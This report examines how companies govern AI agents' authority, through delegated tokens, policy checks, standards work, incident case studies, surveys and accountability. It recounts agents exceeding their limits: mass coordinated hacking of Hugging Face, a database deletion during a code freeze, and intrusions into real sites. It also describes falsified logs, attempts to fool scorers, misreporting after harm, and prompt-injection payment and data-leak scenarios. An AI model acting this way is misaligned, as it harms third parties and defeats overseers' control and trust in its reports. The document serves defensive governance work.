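When one agent passes work to another, the authority behind the request may stay the same or narrow, but must never grow. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that may draft messages but not send them. It shouldn't gain the power to send by passing its draft to an agent that has that power.

Suppose the claims assistant hands its payments to a payments agent, which can pay builders up to 10,000 pounds. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant request 4,000 pounds, the payments agent can pay it under its own authority. Giving each agent its own narrow account doesn't solve this, because the payments agent needs its higher limit for other work. The request has to include the original limit of 500 pounds, so that the payment system applies the lower of the two limits.

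The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents never change their own privileges, and that they delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. In the sofa example, the chain would run from the head of claims to the handler, then to the assistant, then to the payments agent. An investigator could check that no step added any authority.

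### How software enforces a grant

The most detailed public plan for doing this with existing standards is by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity firms Okta and Ping Identity, several of which sell the kind of software they describe. Under a design like theirs, the 400-pound payment might go as follows:

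1. The assistant's wrapper proves its identity and receives a credential that lasts only a short time.
2. The handler signs in and approves the assistant's access, and an authorisation server issues a token, a small signed file that identifies both of them and lists what the assistant may do.
3. The model asks to pay 400 pounds, and the wrapper sends the request with the token attached.
4. Software outside the model checks the request against the insurer's policy.
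5. The payment system exchanges the token for one that is valid only for this payment of 400 pounds, and makes the payment.
6. The system logs the request, the decision and the result.

#### Identity

The assistant needs its own identity. If it logged in as the handler, the payment system would record that the handler had paid for the sofa, and nobody could later tell whether the handler or the assistant had made the payment. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) reports that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, says this kind of impersonation creates an accountability gap that makes investigations nearly impossible.

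Kasselman and colleagues would give each agent exactly one identifier, while Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow. The two recommendations are compatible if the insurer runs a separate copy of the agent for each workflow. One copy could handle household claims and another could handle customer complaints, each with only the permissions it needs. If the workflows shared a single identity, the broadest permissions granted for any of them would apply to all of them.

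Many companies still connect software with a static API key, a long password that rarely changes. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using one as an agent's identity, because anyone who copies the key can use it, and the key doesn't identify who is using it.

#### Delegated tokens

The token in step 2 comes from OAuth, the widely used standard behind the screens where you choose whether an app may access your calendar. OAuth lets a person give an app limited access without handing over a password. In the version for agents, the token has one field for the agent and another for the person it acts for. The payment system must consider both, so it can apply the trainee's 250-pound limit to a request from the assistant.

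The model must never receive the token or any other credential. The wrapper attaches the token after the model has written its request, so a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal it. The instruction might still make the model request a bad payment, which the wrapper would then send with a valid token.

The transaction token in step 5 protects against a different risk, the reuse of a stolen token. A payment may pass through several internal programs, and an attacker who found an ordinary token in one of their log files could use it for another payment. A token fixed at 400 pounds for one transaction can't be used to pay 450 pounds or settle someone else's claim.

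#### The policy check

Engineers call the software that makes the decision in step 4 a policy decision point. The insurer's version might allow a payment only if

- the amount is within the limits of the handler, the assistant and the task;
- the payee is the account on the policy record;
- the claim is open, and nobody has flagged it for fraud;
- the total paid on the claim, including this payment, is within the limit.

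The total matters because ten payments of 400 pounds would each pass a 500-pound test if checked separately, but together they cost the insurer 4,000 pounds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want permission checked on every request, since circumstances can change after an agent starts work. Suppose the assistant gets permission at nine in the morning to pay a claim, and the fraud team flags the claim at noon. If the software reuses the earlier decision, the assistant can still pay at two. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on earlier permission decisions, and an attacker exploits this to reach account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

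Some requests will need a person's approval. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as authorisation, because the payment system has only the agent's report that the person approved. The authorisation server should ask the handler directly, for example through an app on the handler's phone, and record the answer itself. The allied agencies add that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the agent made that decision, it could be persuaded not to ask for approval.

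#### Expiry, revocation and logs

A grant ends at its scheduled expiry unless it is revoked earlier. However, many systems check a token by verifying its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked token may continue to work until it expires.

If the assistant can make two payments a minute, a token with an hour left would allow 120 more payments, or up to 60,000 pounds, while one with five minutes left would allow 10, or up to 5,000 pounds. Short lifetimes therefore limit the damage even when revocation fails. Systems can also subscribe to warnings that a grant has ended. Kasselman and colleagues would require any system that receives one to stop using its stored tokens and decisions without undue delay. Neither short lifetimes nor warnings recover money already paid out.

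Besides the payment, a useful log has to show which agent acted, who or what started the task, what authority the agent used, which tools and data it accessed, and what changed as a result. Bee, CISO of the remote-access software company TeamViewer, gives this list in *Securing the Leap to Autonomous AI* (2026). The agent shouldn't be able to alter these records, and the allied agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. They also warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find.

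### Standards still in progress

OAuth is widely used on the internet, but the rules for applying it to agents are mostly drafts.

#### NIST

NIST is still deciding what to cover in a possible demonstration project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the project in February and asked for comments. Many of its questions are basic, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The project would start with agents inside a company and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November talk, reports over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration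 project as still planned.

#### The IETF

The software identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft plan by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), discussion of the draft at the group's June meeting began from the view that identity has to come before authorisation, and that engineers aren't starting from scratch because AI is software.

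The separate group responsible for OAuth revised its programme this year to include automated agents that act for people, including across several organisations. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) gives a December 2026 target for submitting transaction tokens for approval. Notes from the group's June meeting (IETF, 2026) list several overlapping proposals for agents and include the question "Is it way too early?"

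In May, other engineers proposed another IETF group, on tracing what agents do and who delegated the work. In the discussion, Sweeney (2026) pointed out that some steps in a chain may use older methods such as API keys or browser cookies. Many companies would have this problem. The insurer's assistant might have a modern token naming the handler, but if the payment system is 20 years old and accepts only a shared password, the handler's identity and limit are lost at the last step. The insurer would then have to enforce the limit in software in front of the payment system.

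#### The OpenID Foundation

An October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation (2025) covers existing resources for securing agents and the remaining problems, such as delegated authority and access control for large numbers of agents. It proposed that agents use separate credentials showing that they are acting on someone's behalf, instead of impersonating that person. According to DIGIT, it advised companies to manage agents within the same identity systems they use for everyone else, from setting up an agent's access to removing it. An insurer, for example, should close an assistant's accounts when it retires the assistant, just as it closes an employee's accounts when the employee leaves.

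#### CISA and its allies

The allied guidance came out on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They advise starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, widening access gradually, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

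The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the claims assistant, which reads medical reports and bank details. The advice isn't binding, and the insurer might decide that a 400-pound payment is low-risk, but it would be harder to call a medical report non-sensitive. The insurer could get closer to the advice by sending injury claims to handlers and giving the assistant only property damage claims, with bank details visible only to the payment system.

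Even with all of this work, the company still has to do the hardest step, which is translating a broad instruction, such as "handle household claims", into specific permissions. Kasselman and colleagues explicitly exclude this step, and they don't propose a standard format for policies. Standards can reliably carry a 500-pound limit from one system to another, but the insurer still has to work out that the assistant needs a limit per claim as well as per payment.

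### Is authority the root problem?

Some people in the industry argue that the other concerns are really authority problems. Their case is strongest for prompt injection, because a hidden instruction can make an assistant do only what its permissions allow. An attacker who takes over an assistant that can read only the policy wording gains almost nothing, however easy it is to fool. A company can also change an assistant's permissions today, but must wait for the provider to make the model harder to fool.

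Rogge argues this case forcefully in *Confidentiality is not security*. He is the founder and chief executive of EnforceAuth, which sells software for checking permissions, so he benefits if companies agree with him. He is responding to people who see encrypted memory and other forms of confidential computing as the answer to AI security. He points out that an agent in a perfectly protected machine will still carry out an instruction to send away a customer database or wire money to an attacker. By "authorization gap," Rogge means that nothing checks, at the moment of each action, whether the agent may take that action on that resource in those circumstances.

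Rogge also separates what a model is willing to do from what it is permitted to do. Training a model to be helpful can make it more willing to comply with a harmful request that sounds like a reasonable business task. He accepts that confidential computing and permission checks work well together, but fears that companies will buy confidential computing, consider the problem solved and never build the permission checks. If a company has only one budget for protecting AI while it runs, he thinks it should spend it on permission checks.

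He suggests asking three things about any agent: what checks each tool call, who reviewed the permissions on every account the agent uses, and how much damage it could do if an attacker took it over. These questions are useful regardless of who sells the products that address them.

#### Harm within the grant

Bee points out that an agent can have valid permissions and still act outside its intended purpose, because of an error, manipulated input or a fault in a connected system. He therefore wants companies to monitor what agents do after they get access, and to be able to reverse it. The forged repair quote is an example, because a permission check would approve the 400-pound payment every time.

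Data leaks are a harder case for Rogge. Suppose the insurer lets the assistant read household claim files and send email. A hidden instruction in a claimant's email makes it open another customer's medical report and send the contents to that claimant. The assistant has permission to read the file and write to the claimant, so both actions are allowed. Zeltser similarly says that injected instructions can make an agent fetch data its task never needed, using queries it was entitled to run.

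A defender of Rogge's view could reply that the grant was too broad, since the first step would fail if the assistant could open only this claimant's file. That works here, and the insurer should make the change, but it doesn't work for an agent that needs more than one customer's data, such as one that compares neighbours' claims after a flood to look for fraud. The insurer could forbid that agent to send one customer's information to another, but to enforce the rule, the software would have to track which file each sentence of an email came from. Checking the agent's permission to send email doesn't provide that information. Booth and colleagues list data-flow tracking as an area of work separate from authorisation.

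If authority includes every rule about what should happen to data, such as the one about customers' information, then any security failure is an authority failure by definition, and calling it one doesn't help a CISO decide what to buy or fix first.

#### Harm without an agent

A thief who copies a model's weights from a provider's servers doesn't use the claims assistant or its permissions. The theft may involve a failure of authority over people, such as an engineer having access to files that the job didn't require. But the remedy is then for the provider to control access, and changing the insurer's assistant won't help. Some thefts bypass permissions altogether, for example by reading decrypted weights from a machine's memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

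A more common exception is staff pasting documents into chatbots. A claims handler is allowed to open a claim file, and the chatbot that receives it may have no tools. The insurer can forbid pasting and install software to block it, but those controls apply to employees and their browsers, not to the chatbot.

Rogge says most current breaches involve agents with too much access, but he names no cases. The evidence partly supports him. Excessive agency ranked third on OWASP's 2026 list, and recorded incidents support its place there. But nearly nine in ten of the AI alerts that Netskope counted concerned sensitive data going to AI applications. Alerts aren't breaches, but these suggest that over-privileged agents are only part of the problem. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permissions for agents third among their priorities and confidential computing fourth, a much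 smaller gap than Rogge's argument implies.

His advice on spending suits some companies better than others. The insurer rents its model, so the provider is responsible for protecting the memory of the machines that run it. The insurer controls what the assistant may read, send and pay, so it should probably spend its next pound on permissions. A laboratory with an unreleased model on its servers has much more to lose if someone reads their memory, and shouldn't put off encrypting it until its agents' permissions are in order.

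## What happens when agents exceed their permission without an attacker?

Agents sometimes exceed their permission without an outsider tricking them. In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Most of the well-documented cases come from AI developers' own tests, and the known harm has been limited. Surveys suggest that milder cases are common in ordinary companies, but surveys are a poor measure of the resulting damage.

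### Three ways to exceed a permission

The claims assistant could go beyond what the insurer wants in three ways:

- The permission is too wide. The insurer meant the assistant to handle household claims, but its account also opens motor files, and it reads one while looking for a missing receipt.
- The permission is unclear. The head of claims tells it to "clear the storm backlog", and it pays claims without the usual photographs. The instruction could mean that, or it could mean working through the claims in the normal way.
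- The agent ignores a clear limit. The system prompt forbids it to contact repair firms, but it can't finish a claim without a quote, so it emails one anyway.

One incident can involve more than one of these failures, and a company that misjudges which one it had may fix the wrong thing.

### Laboratory tests

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its target, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet, though they could install software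 through an internal package service.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used that service as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so they could cheat.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had found how to work out the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read that a scorer would also check their method, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

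According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also took over a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

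This was mainly a case of agents ignoring a clear limit. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task was to exploit the practice target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Nobody had given any agent on the message board the power to authorise anything. A small minority of agents refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

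OpenAI lacked several controls that might have prevented this. The agents shared credentials for the package service, which had its own connection to the internet, so a flaw in that service let them get online. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that its customers' models run with, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It later found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

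OpenAI also has a chain-of-thought monitor, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

People missed warnings too. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents moving through the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report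 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't know about the hack while it was happening. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

The evidence about the agents' behaviour is unusually good because METR and the research organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. But three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of which controls were missing comes from OpenAI.

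The transcripts also show why an agent shouldn't be able to alter its own logs. At least 96 of them contained false records of what an agent had run, all apparently small trials. The agents falsified these records to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but a false log would mislead an auditor whatever the motive.

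An ordinary company is unlikely to see anything on this scale, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days, and had asked them to hack. The lesson about impossible tasks applies more easily to ordinary companies. A claims assistant that must settle a claim but can't get a repair quote could invent one or take one from another customer's file.

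#### Anthropic's tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had permission to attack simulated systems. They had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

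The missing control was a network that was actually closed. The permission was also unclear because it rested on a false description of the environment. Anthropic didn't accept that as a full excuse. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

A second report in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered Anthropic's everyday use of Claude as well as its tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect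 and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it saw open access as the control it had got wrong.

METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with outside researchers. Until they do, nobody can calculate how often agents exceed their permission, because which cases are known depends on who looked for them and who chose to publish.

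### Incidents outside hacking tests

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did recover it. Lemkin described the incident in public posts.

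The agent ignored a clear limit, but it could delete live data only because its credentials were too broad. The freeze was text in a conversation and did not restrict those credentials. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company started separating development databases from live ones.

In the Australian case of June 2026, the agent's task was equally ordinary: researching public spending on medicines. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it got into a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and accessed non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) identifies it as an OpenAI agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,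 Albanese reveals*, 2026).

Albanese revealed the incident only in September, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

Pogorelec doesn't say whether a customer or OpenAI set the task, so this may not have been business use. It is still a useful warning for businesses, because many use agents for similar research. Permission to study public spending doesn't reasonably extend to non-public files. The portal should have refused access, but a company can't rely on every website its agent visits to do that. A control on the agent could have limited it to published pages on approved sites.

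### Matching controls to failures

| Failure | Example | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The permission is too wide | Replit's agent had credentials that could delete live data | Least privilege, lists of allowed actions, separate test and live systems, expiry dates |
| The permission is unclear | Claude's instructions described real systems as simulated | A written scope, an accurate description of the surroundings, an instruction to stop and ask |
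| The agent ignores a clear limit | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Limits enforced by other software, monitoring, a fast way to stop the agent, better training of the model |

Better wording is the easiest of these controls to apply, and it helps when an agent has misunderstood an instruction. It would have done little for Lemkin, whose instruction was already clear. Rewriting a limit more firmly is unlikely to be enough when an agent acknowledges the limit in its reasoning and breaks it anyway.

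Narrowing an agent's permissions is usually the best place to start, because it works whatever the cause. An agent that can't delete live data won't do so through misunderstanding or by disregarding an instruction. A company can also narrow permissions without knowing how the model reasons.

But software that enforces a limit can have flaws, and the Hugging Face case shows that persistent agents may find them. OpenAI considered its closed test environment secure, but agents got out through unknown weaknesses in the package service. A company that relies on one barrier therefore needs another way, such as monitoring, to detect when that barrier has failed. OpenAI similarly concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of each other.

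The company can also give an agent fewer reasons to exceed its permission. OpenAI is now training its models to report the problem, ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. The insurer can't retrain its provider's model, but it can always allow the assistant to refer the task to a handler, so that the assistant doesn't have to invent a quote when one is missing.

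### How common is it in business?

Four surveys from 2026 asked companies about their agents. Each was paid for by a security vendor that sells something that would help with the problem the survey found.

Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The figure doesn't show how much was at stake in those decisions, because letting an assistant close a finished claim would count the same as letting it pay one.

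*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in the past year, 26% of respondents had an AI agent or tool connect to a system without security approval, 24% had AI access data it shouldn't have reached, and 24% had it produce or trigger an unauthorised action. The broader figure of 76% for any "issue or warning sign" is much less informative because it also counts bad advice, which doesn't involve an agent exceeding its permission. It includes the 35% who said AI had made a recommendation that would have created a risk if followed.

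Illumio also asked respondents to choose their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, at 25%, although 69% had agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, thinks companies put off setting limits because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. He says they plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but "that day rarely comes". This is plausible, and the expiry dates in Zeltser's matrix are one way to make companies revisit the limits.

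The last-place ranking may exaggerate companies' neglect of permissions, however. Respondents could choose only two controls, and "outside containment" ranked near the top. A list of permitted actions enforced by other software is a kind of containment, so some companies that define permissions may have chosen that answer instead.

Trellix, which sells software for detecting and responding to attacks, surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to Pogorelec, 95% of these companies had at least one insider incident in the past year with some connection to AI agents or similar systems. That figure is less alarming given that it counts any link, however minor the incident, and that 98% of the companies had some kind of insider incident. A large company has many incidents a year, and it is counted if an agent played a part in just one of them.

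The average share of insider incidents is more useful. Trellix's respondents attributed 28% to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users, and 29% to deliberate abuse by those people. The averages weight each company's own estimate equally, whether it had two incidents or two hundred, but they still suggest that people cause most insider incidents.

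The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for the interfaces through which software and agents connect. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. In the survey, 29% reported a measurable impact and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. Those two shares add up to about 65%, so near-misses probably make up more than half of the total.

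EMA also found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. About 30% of agent pilots had been abandoned, and many left behind working credentials that nobody had revoked.

Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 CISOs and other senior security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (Okta, 2026). Fewer than half were confident they could identify all their agents (47%), control what those agents access (46%) or authorise what individual agents do (45%). A third of respondents were in Britain and a quarter in Japan. The American results are based on about 43 people.

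Okta reports that companies with "advanced" management of AI identities stop misbehaving agents faster. Half of them could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. But the companies rated themselves, and the comparison is nearly circular because Okta's description of the advanced level already included automated, real-time access controls.

On one point the surveys agree fairly well, which is how few companies have the means to notice and stop an agent that goes too far:

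| What companies can do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| See and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio |
| Identify all their agents, with confidence | 47% | Okta |
| Check an agent's authority at the moment it acts | 34% | EMA |
| Detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32% | EMA |
| Revoke an agent's access within minutes | 26% | Okta |

These figures are self-assessments, and respondents tend to rate themselves more favorably when questions are vague. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said yes when asked more narrowly about auditing every action. The real shares may be lower still.

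None of the surveys measures losses, and none cleanly separates agents that exceeded their permissions on their own from agents that an attacker had manipulated. An "unauthorised action" could have started with an undiscovered instruction hidden in an email.

Slow detection matters more for agents than for people. Trellix's respondents took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In that time, an AI claims assistant making two wrong payments a minute could make 1,800, worth up to 900,000 pounds, a total that a dishonest human handler would struggle to reach in a year.

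### Human approval

The most obvious remedy is to make an agent ask first, which works well when the problem is visible in the request. A handler can see that a payee differs from the policy record, and Lemkin would presumably have refused a request to delete his database.

Requiring approval doesn't stop actions an agent takes without asking. OpenAI's agents asked each other for permission but did not ask a person. A harmful request can also look sound because it rests on false evidence, as with a forged repair quote, or because it does harm only in combination with other steps.

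People also approve agents' requests too readily. Most of the developers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. Older research on attention and automation helps to explain this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A handler checking payments has a similar task, because almost every request is fine.

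*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people supervising automated systems. It found that people check less carefully when they are doing other work at the same time, and that this affects experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure it. Handlers also have an incentive to approve payments, since refusing one means an explanation and a delay, while approving it usually causes them no trouble.

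The decision at OpenAI on 27 June was a different kind of mistake from clicking through routine prompts. The on-call staff had investigated an alert and knew that agents were using a message board to move through the network, but they advised against stopping the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also set clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

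#### Thousands of agents

Human approval takes more staff time as companies add agents. If 1,000 agents each made 20 requests a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each request, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and notes that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard.

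One alternative is to give people fewer actions to approve. Nandakumara considers it "a losing battle" to anticipate everything a persistent agent might try, and would strictly limit what it can reach. EMA recommends checking an agent's authority each time it acts, and building automatic detection and containment before deploying more agents. In both cases, software makes the routine decisions under rules that people set in advance.

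Another option is to have a second AI system review the first. An automatic reviewer can read every request and doesn't get bored. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on a set of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

An AI reviewer can still make poor judgements. METR found that when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts, it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. A reviewing agent suggested this might be less worrying than it looked because other agents on the message board had approved it. A company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it a written statement of what the agent is permitted to do, so that it can check each action against it, and tell it whose approval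 counts.

The third approach is to stop the agent automatically when something looks wrong. OpenAI's eventual goal is for severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. Automatic shutdowns will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so they suit tasks that can safely be paused.

The insurer could combine these approaches. Ordinary software would settle routine payments within the limits, and handlers would see only the few requests that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. If payments in any hour exceeded, say, three times the normal total, the software would suspend the assistant's access to the payment system until a duty manager restored it. A real storm would sometimes trigger the suspension, and some claimants would wait until morning for their money.

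## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

The company that deploys an agent generally answers to customers, courts and regulators for what the agent does. Inside the company, the business leader who wanted the agent is usually the best person to take responsibility for the outcome, provided the CISO can set security conditions and stop the agent. The company does not have full control over the agent, because other firms can block it from their systems and the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw the model.

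### Who should own the risk inside the company?

Suppose the claims assistant pays 40 claims it should have refused overnight. The insurer could reasonably hold the head of claims, the CISO, the IT department or a committee responsible.

The head of claims asked for the assistant and benefits from it. If each month it saves 15 pounds of handlers' time on each of 1,000 claims and makes ten wrong payments averaging 300 pounds, the insurer saves 15,000 pounds and loses 3,000. Someone who knows the claims business should judge whether that is worthwhile. But a head of claims with a savings target has a reason to be optimistic, and may not know whether a provider's test results for prompt injection apply to this assistant.

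The CISO is better placed to judge those results and has less to gain from an early launch. The CISO's team also responds to security incidents already. However, a CISO who answers for the losses and gets no credit for the savings has a strong incentive to refuse. The CISO also has no special knowledge of how many doubtful carpet claims an insurer should pay.

The IT department creates the assistant's accounts, maintains its software and can probably switch it off fastest. IT is therefore a natural choice to answer for outages and faulty updates, but not for the payment limit.

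A committee can include people whom the other members might otherwise forget to consult. Only 11% of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey considered legal, compliance and risk teams critical to achieving their objectives, yet a lawyer might be the first to ask whether the assistant's letters commit the insurer to paying. But committees are slow, and nobody can call one in an emergency at night.

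Slow approval has its own risks. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS gains from faster approval because it sells the computing that such experiments use. A committee can avoid much of the delay by writing its rules in advance. The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

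Many companies haven't settled who answers for what an AI agent does. One in eight of Yu and Zeltser's respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable for AI security. Deloitte reports that 80% of automation leaders plan to speed up their investment in agents, but only 21% of organisations say they have mature ways of governing them.

Deloitte recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, with one person ultimately accountable for the outcome. This division of roles is sensible, though Deloitte sells advice on the subject. At the insurer, the head of claims would be accountable, the head of IT would run the system and the CISO would oversee the risk. The committee would write the general rules.

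The insurer also needs a rule for when the three owners disagree. The CISO should be able to stop the assistant without the head of claims' consent. If the head of claims wants to launch it against the CISO's advice, both should sign a note of the objection. If the possible loss is large, the chief executive should decide.

### The company answers for its agent's words

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and then applied for the discount, but the airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

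In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot told a customer. Air Canada had argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

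The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's wrong statement, not an action it took. Under the same reasoning, though, the insurer would struggle to blame the model if its assistant told a claimant that the policy covered a new wardrobe and the claimant bought one. In Britain the claimant could take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances.

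California has written a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

As Trent (2026) writes in *Don't Anoint the Agents*, a board or regulator won't accept "the model decided" as an answer and will want the name of the person responsible.

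#### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in, so the two sides mainly dispute how blameworthy the company was.

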